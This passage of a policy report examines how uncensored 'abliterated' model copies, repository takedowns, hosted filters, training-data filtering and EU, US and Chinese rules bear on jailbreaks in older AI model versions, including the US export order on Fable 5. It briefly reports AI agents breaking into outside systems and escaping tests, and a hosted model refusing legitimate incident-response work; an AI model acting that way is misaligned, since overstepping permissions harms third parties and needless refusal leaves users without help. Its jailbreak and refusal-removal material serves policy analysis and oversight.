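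10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified a quarter as openly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

These altered copies limit what any fix can achieve. If a developer releases a version that resists a known jailbreak, the altered copies of the old version stay as they were, and people can alter the new version in the same way. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared recent models with their predecessors and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove. For nine of the ten models whose availability it discusses, somebody had already published an altered copy.

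A fix to the official model still protects people who use it in good faith, such as the customers of a company's chatbot. It does little to stop someone who wants help with a crime, because that person can download a model that doesn't refuse. For the same reason, a newly published jailbreak for an open-weight model usually gives determined criminals very little they didn't already have. It mainly affects products built with the official version, and Cisco's tests suggest that many of those are easy to jailbreak without added safeguards.

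### What repositories can remove

Since developers can do so little, the companies that distribute or run the models hold most of the remaining control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although determined ones can find copies elsewhere. That seems right, since a failed search may put off someone with a passing interest in misuse but won't stop an organised criminal group.

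Hugging Face has removed harmful material when people reported it. After LAION withdrew its dataset, Thorn found and reported what appeared to be a copy on Hugging Face, which went through its moderation process with the user and then disabled access. Hugging Face has been more cautious in disputed cases. After an early request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5 over intellectual property, titled *Legal issue(s)*, it flagged the model as possibly disputed, asked Runway and Stability AI to explain themselves publicly, and waited for a formal legal request.

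Hugging Face has not always been consistent about which models it removes. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing, partly because they impersonated him without consent, but kept similar models of Joe Biden.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to delete models just because their refusals have been removed. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 of these "abliterated" models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate what a terrorist could do. A rule against every altered model would take away these uses along with the malicious ones. A narrower rule could cover models trained for fraud, malware or child abuse, though a repository would often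 have to judge a model's purpose from a short description.

If Hugging Face wanted to reduce the supply of uncensored models, it would do better to look at the accounts that repackage them than at the people who alter them. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original alterations, most of them only once, while three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs says copies of them persist elsewhere, and others could take over the repackaging, which is mostly automated. Even so, removing a large account probably makes many obscure models harder to find in a usable form.

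Removal works less well when repositories act separately. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users moved models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai deleted them. Some users shared software that transferred the files in batches. Repositories could exchange digital fingerprints of files they have removed, as other websites do for known abuse images. This would catch exact copies but miss models that have been compressed or retrained, because their files are different.

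### Services that run open-weight models

A commercial service has far more control than a repository because it runs the model itself. It can put a classifier in front of an open-weight model, suspend a customer who misuses it, or retire an old version, as Microsoft and AWS do.

Each service decides whether to add such a filter. In an audit published in August, Agarwal (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its developer's own service, with a filter running, and at another company that ran the official weights with no filter in front. The results differed materially, but the filter can't explain the whole difference, because only the first set-up let the model reason before answering. Still, a customer who reads a safety report on Kimi K3 and then buys it from a different host may get a product that behaves quite differently from the one tested.

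Most large services have little interest in altered models. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. But some companies specialise in them. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it. Other users have since made 73 copies of that version on Hugging Face. Filters at reputable hosts won't affect customers who choose a service like Venice.ai.

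Companies that host models matter most for the largest ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly 60 times what a high-end home graphics card has. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to go through a hosting company, which can monitor and filter what they do. A criminal group with money could still rent servers and run the model privately, and companies that rent out servers usually know little about what runs on them.

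This advantage may not last long for any level of capability. Small models keep improving, and people who publish altered models already concentrate on those with 3 to 8 billion weights because models of that size run on ordinary hardware.

### Removing skills before release

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights, so one precaution is to offer the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and US government institutes tested the model's hacking skills between those dates. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. But eleven days is a short time for testing, and breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing.

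Developers can also test what a model could do if misused. Before publishing its open-weight GPT-OSS models, OpenAI trained them to perform malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this sensible in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but object that OpenAI set its own standard with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and published no comparable tests. Comparing a model with existing ones also allows the accepted level of danger to rise with each release.

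A more lasting precaution is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that someone who removes a model's refusals still has to teach it that knowledge. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes an experiment in which filtering out information about biological hazards made a model about ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than earlier methods had. Those methods added protection after the main training run, and it typically failed after a few dozen steps of retraining, or a couple of hundred at best.

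Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt on GPT-OSS. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. They are unsure whether it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to Antipov, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It wanted to preserve general programming skill without publishing weights that would extend what AI could do in cyberattacks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions.

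The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the filtered model, at 81%, was still much better at hacking than the one people could already download. Much of the gain probably came from general improvements in programming, which Moonshot could hardly have filtered out without making the product worse.

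Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Once they are public, it can't withdraw them, even if somebody finds a way to restore the missing skills with further training. That would still take suitable data and, for a model of this size, a lot of computing power. Filtering therefore gives some protection, and it is one of the few measures that stay with every copy.

### What users gain from a model nobody can withdraw

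Nobody can recall published weights, so nobody can take a model away from the people who rely on it. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost it for more than two weeks. A government could not have cut off people running a model on their own computers. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) similarly points out that if a developer stops publishing weights or changes its licence, an organisation can keep using the version it has and train it further.

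Public weights benefit researchers in particular. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined papers that used closed models from the major companies and found that 34.3% relied on at least one model that its developer had shut down by June 2026. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that open weights solve this because a known version stays fixed, though researchers should keep their own copy in case the official one disappears. Outsiders can also examine the weights directly, which helps them find out why a jailbreak works. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the risks, note that DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced ones.

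Filters that users can't turn off sometimes block legitimate users. Andrew Ng gives an example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter from July 2026. After an OpenAI agent accidentally broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the records of the attack, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers, which also avoided sending passwords and other sensitive data to anyone else.

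Ng concludes that openness makes cyber defence easier and that some companies exaggerate the dangers to hold back competitors. One incident isn't enough to establish that, since attackers can use GLM 5.2 as privately as Hugging Face did. A trusted-access scheme at the hosted service might also have solved the problem, but it would have depended on the company approving the user, and Hugging Face needed help during an attack.

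Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the automated tool for removing refusals, told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his tool available even if repositories delete the models people make with it. His worry about power is reasonable, but it is a better argument for publishing weights than for removing every refusal, because a user can have a stable, private model that still refuses to help with a bombing.

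An organisation that keeps an open-weight model for years has to find out about new jailbreaks, add its own filters and decide when the model has become too risky to use, all of which a hosted service would otherwise do. A large company can assign staff to this, but a charity that had a volunteer install a chatbot in 2024 may not know which version of the model it is running.

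## What EU law requires of models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act gives developers duties that continue after they release a model. Developers of the most advanced models must keep certain large-scale risks under control for as long as people use those models. None of these duties requires a developer to fix a particular jailbreak or retire a particular version. However, since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

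The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many kinds of product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Most well-known chatbots easily meet both criteria. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

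### The August 2027 deadline

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply. EU legislators moved many of the Act's dates in July 2026 but kept this deadline, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

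The relevant date is when a model first became available in the EU, so GPT-4o counts as a 2024 model even for a business that signed up later. The table assumes that each model became available in the EU when it launched.

| Model | Launch | When the duties bind | Probable status in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2 August 2027 | Off OpenAI's API; fine-tuned versions still on Azure |
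| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Retired |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Since launch | Retired by Anthropic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 2 August 2027 | Still in circulation |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Since launch | Still in circulation |

These dates also depend on what counts as a model. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the long first stage, which gives a model its general abilities) as the same model, including later versions. The law firm Orrick, in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), reads this to mean that further work by the original developer never creates a new model.

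DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, in August 2025, after the cut-off, but built it by continuing to train the base model of V3, which came out in December 2024. On the Commission's reading, V3.1 is the same model as V3, so DeepSeek has until 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, and could make the same argument if that version shares a pre-training run with Opus 4. Outsiders generally can't tell which Claude versions share a run, so the table's entry for Opus 4.6 is inferred from the dates and is not certain.

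Companies will have retired most of the older hosted models before the deadline. Exceptions include the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on Azure, which should remain available for two months after it, and possibly Opus 3, which Anthropic still offers on Claude.ai.

Open-weight models don't disappear in this way. Of the eight that Cisco tested with conversational attacks, six came out before the cut-off (those from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft, Zhipu AI and Google), and arguably DeepSeek's did too. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, probably took too little training to count as general-purpose. This mostly supports the inference that by August 2027 the extended deadline will mainly concern open-weight models. But most of their developers will have to do very little to meet it, because the Act exempts many open-source models from part of its rules and applies its safety duties only to the largest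 models.

A different transition rule may give some businesses a reason to keep an old model. The Act has separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which legislators have postponed to 2027 and 2028. A system already on the market before these requirements apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption doesn't cover systems meant for use by public authorities. Replacing the model inside a recruitment tool could count as a significant change. If it does, a company might keep an old model with known jailbreaks to avoid the new requirements.

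The Act's bans have no such exemption for older systems. The July amendments added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They matter most for old image generators and probably don't cover the written role-play that TechCrunch got from Opus 4.6.

### Duties that continue after release

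Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep the model's technical documentation up to date and show it to the authorities on request. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires developers to give businesses that build the model into their products information that provides a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations.

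A jailbreak that works most of the time looks like a limitation that a business would want to know about, but the Act's list of required information doesn't mention known vulnerabilities. A developer that said nothing about a published jailbreak could therefore argue, though not very persuasively, that it had complied.

The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the four duties in Article 55. The developer must:

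- test the model, including with deliberate attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack

The last duty aims to prevent theft or sabotage, such as somebody copying the weights of a closed model, and has little to do with users who jailbreak a model. The reporting duty is also narrow, because a serious incident normally means that the model contributed to an outcome such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or the breakdown of critical infrastructure. Publishing a jailbreak is not itself an incident, though harm that somebody causes with it could be.

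The Commission says in its guidelines that developers must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's entire lifecycle, which starts with pre-training and includes the time it is in use. Developers can combine routine monitoring with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. Nothing in these requirements lets a developer stop assessing and reducing a model's risks because a newer version has come out.

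### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

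The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, addresses jailbreaks more directly than the Act does. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. They also promise to monitor for problems after release, through channels such as user feedback and bug bounties. If they have good reason to think their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, they must update the report they gave the AI Office. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they must add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

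A new jailbreak could trigger all of this for an old version, but the duty depends on the level of risk. The signatory initially judges that risk itself, and it can leave the jailbreak unfixed if it concludes the risk is still acceptable.

The code also requires less attention to older models in two ways. The requirement to update reports at least every six months applies only to signatories' most capable models on the market. The commitment to protect a model's weights from theft ends once someone has published a more capable model for download. Both limits make sense if the danger comes from capability, but they also mean that signatories tend to shift their routine checks to the newest models while any jailbreaks in older ones still work.

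### When leaving a jailbreak open could breach the Act

If somebody published a jailbreak that got an advanced hosted model to give detailed, accurate help with making a biological weapon, and the developer knew and did nothing, the Commission could reasonably say that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The code names four such dangers: weapons of mass destruction (including biological weapons), loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so the developer could add a classifier, retire the version or do something else that worked.

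The Opus 4.6 role-play jailbreak is much harder to fit into these rules. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant effect on the EU market. A regulator could point to the risk for children, since the definition includes public health and fundamental rights, and the code calls for signatories to look for dangers beyond the four it names. But Anthropic would have a strong argument that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, because many weaker models can also write explicit role-play. Other EU laws on consumers and children may matter more in such a case.

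Age weakens the case for action on the more serious dangers too. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so help that only a few models could give in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027. A large old model doesn't automatically leave the systemic-risk group, because the amount of computing used to train it doesn't change. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission itself added to the group. The developer of a large old model would therefore still have the duties, even though there would probably be less and less risk to reduce.

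The Commission interprets "model" broadly, which makes old versions harder to ignore. If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came from one pre-training run, they would count as one model, and a fix to Opus 4.7 alone would leave part of that model unrepaired. Anthropic couldn't easily argue that it had dealt with a serious risk while still selling the version with that risk.

The same idea could cause problems for open-weight developers, because the Commission counts use as part of a model's lifecycle and people may use downloaded copies for decades. The Commission presumably doesn't expect developers to keep assessing a forgotten model forever, but the guidelines give no end date.

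### What the Commission can demand

The duties have bound developers of newer models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can request documents and information, test models itself or through independent experts, and request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the changes it may request "where necessary and appropriate":

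- steps to comply with the general duties, such as documentation
- measures against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

A developer that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to take measures during those talks, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. I would be surprised if the Commission went further than this for a vulnerable old version.

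 In practice, an agreed classifier or an earlier retirement date would probably settle most such cases.

As the Commission uses the term, a "model" can include several versions, so recalling a model could in theory also take safer versions off the market. A restriction would be more precise. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a restriction could make certain versions or functions unavailable in the EU, and advises software teams to make models switchable through configuration.

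The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and may use formal powers where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

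On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". He was answering a question about OpenAI agents that had attacked outside systems. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

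The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). These would be the first cases under the AI Act. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). There is no public record of the Commission restricting or recalling any model so far.

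Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents in which agents escaped from tests. These cases may do little to settle how the Act applies to old versions. One possible objection to applying it is that the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but that objection would not apply to a published jailbreak in a model already on sale.

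The AI Office may also be too small to pursue less dramatic problems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With limited staff, the office will probably look at the newest models first.

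Outsiders can alert the AI Office to old versions. A business that builds a model into its own product has a legal right to complain about the developer, and Mätzler reports that the Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. These tools could help someone like the researcher whose reports about Opus 4.6 got only automatic replies.

### What recall could mean for downloaded weights

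The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products, but not for the models inside them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), withdrawal means any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. The Commission would presumably apply the same ideas to models.

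The developer of a hosted model can recall it simply by switching it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June on American orders.

Nobody can switch off downloaded weights, but the definition of a recall covers measures "aiming to" achieve a result, so a serious attempt might be enough to comply. The developer would have to delete the official files and ask repositories, hosting companies and known users to delete their copies. Many businesses would probably cooperate, since few want to be found running a model that the EU has recalled.

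The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall on these terms wouldn't cover someone running a model at home for private use. That person may have kept the model because of its jailbreaks.

The Commission also can't use Article 93 against a repository that only stores the files. The power applies to providers, and under the guidelines a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains the provider. The Act has rules for distributors, but it defines them as companies that supply AI systems, and a set of weights may not count as an AI system on its own. Unless repositories helped, a recall under the AI Act could easily achieve as little as Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

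### Open-source models

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. All open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If a model has systemic risk, the exemption ends and its developer has all the duties of a closed model's developer.

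To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model freely, and must not charge for the model. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence should pass. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and the Commission says that limits based on user numbers disqualify a licence.

Meta will therefore probably have to document Llama 3.3 by August 2027, but it may have no safety duties for the model, even though most of Cisco's conversational attacks on it succeeded. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, a little under the systemic-risk line. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations,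 which is over the line, so it would have to assess and reduce that model's systemic risks, even though people downloaded it years ago.

The guidelines let a developer verify users before they download a model without losing the exemption, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly. The developer can then use the list of verified users to warn them later. It can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. It is less clear whether it could require users to install a safer version, because the guidelines cover limits on where people use a model but not on which version they use.

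### When a modifier becomes the provider

Anyone who modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original did. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

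Very few people will reach this threshold. Training Llama 3.3 on a further billion tokens, a large job for a hobbyist, would take about 4 × 10^20 operations, or about one five-thousandth of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less computation than that, so the people who made the thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face would not become providers under this test.

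The compute figure is only an indication, though. The underlying principle is that a modifier becomes the provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Stripping the refusals from a very capable model could greatly increase its risk with almost no compute. The Commission could therefore argue that whoever did so is responsible for the altered model, but it would be departing from its own compute test and would first have to identify that person.

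The original developer is easier to find. If it has signed the code and its model has systemic risk, it has promised to guard against hostile fine-tuning, which gives it another reason to filter dangerous material out of the training data before release.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, has the kind of repair duty that the AI Act lacks. It applies to hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Under the text as adopted, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

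One part of the law has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty covers older products too.

How far the law applies to AI models depends on how people get them. A model that a company sells only through an API is generally a cloud service and falls outside the law. An app that users install is a covered product, as is any remote processing that its manufacturer designed and the app needs to work. The law therefore seems to cover the servers that run the model for OpenAI's ChatGPT phone app, but it probably doesn't cover the same model when it is reached through the API. A toy or laptop with a built-in model would be covered as a whole.

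The law may not cover downloadable weights, because it defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. It also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that sells a product containing an open-weight model has to check the components it uses, so in practice that company, rather than the model's developer, may have to deal with a weakness in the model.

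It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, which the law defines as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Hidden instructions on a web page that make an AI agent send out its user's files fit that description well, but a user who persuades a chatbot to write something prohibited has not obviously attacked anyone's computer. The Commission has to publish guidance on how the law applies to remote processing, open-source software and support periods, which could settle some of these points, though not necessarily this one.

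If the law does apply, a manufacturer may limit its fixes to the latest version only if users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their hardware or software. Phone app users can usually switch on those terms, but a business that had to rewrite its code when Claude dropped the temperature setting could not. A developer with such customers would have to fix the old version too.

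## What US and Chinese rules and government orders require

In June 2026 the US in effect forced a model off the market over a jailbreak, which the European Commission is not publicly known to have done. The US government used export law, which Congress wrote to control what leaves the country. US state laws and China's rules for AI services come closer to setting ongoing duties, but none specifies when a developer must retire an old version.

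### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, and a transfer included giving access to any foreign person, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it.

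Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

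Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly because the order covered foreigners from every country.

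It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But this "deemed export" requires a release of the technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

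Commerce could reply that foreign users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay disputes this argument, noting that export rules don't treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

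A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

### Why an export rule worked as a recall

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off for everyone.

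This depended heavily on who the customers were. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, which had a short list of known users. It gave no such exemption for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use.

The order also worked because Anthropic ran the models. A similar letter about downloadable weights would have achieved very little and might not have been lawful. Export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. That exemption fits published weights much better than hosted models, though according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed it even for a hosted model.

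The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's older models stayed online. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order mattered especially to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. Businesses that had pinned their software to Opus 4.8 or Opus 4.6 were unaffected, so in this case an older version was more reliable.

In 0DIN's tests, Opus 4.8 was much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, and Anthropic later found that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done under the reported jailbreak. The government may still have had reason to single out the newest models, because it feared that people would gain access to Mythos 5's much stronger hacking capabilities. But the order was meant to keep one dangerous model from foreigners, and it did not address versions with known vulnerabilities in general.

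### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company was to blame for the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to lead the administration's AI policy, gave the government's account on 13 June, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

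Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, saying that the same standard, applied generally, would halt nearly all releases of advanced models.

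Both accounts can be mostly true. Amodei may have declined to act because Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, and officials would have seen that as a refusal to fix a dangerous flaw. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic did not say whether anyone had asked it to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the letter arrived. Sacks was reporting second-hand, and he presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

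The published evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The company says the technique did not unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5, and the government has not published evidence that it did. If it had, Sacks would be right to argue that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious. Anthropic also says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

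There may have been other reasons for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon over military use of its models, but Sacks denied that the lawsuit was connected to the order.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter to the company, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The government got a fix within 18 days, much less than the 60 days' notice in Anthropic's ordinary retirement policy. But every customer lost both models, including Americans to whom the order did not apply.

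The process was also hard for outsiders to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

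### The executive order and the White House accord

The federal government's other main measures deal mostly with models that are not yet on sale. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days.

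That scheme includes no steps for a developer to take on a version it has already released. Other parts of the order could affect older models indirectly. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists better coordination on software vulnerabilities and a higher priority for prosecuting cybercrime that uses AI. A prosecutor could presumably bring such a case whichever version the criminal had used, but this would punish the person who misused the model without fixing the jailbreak.

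The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler made clear that refusing could have consequences, telling the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Commerce used those tools on a model that was already public, so it could in principle use them on any hosted version. But it would be harder to argue that a two-year-old model was an emerging technology essential to national security.

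After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It also promised the government early access, but only to models that advance the state of the art. The jailbreak promise has no such limit, so it could cover Opus 4.6 as well as Fable 5, but nobody can fine Anthropic for breaking it.

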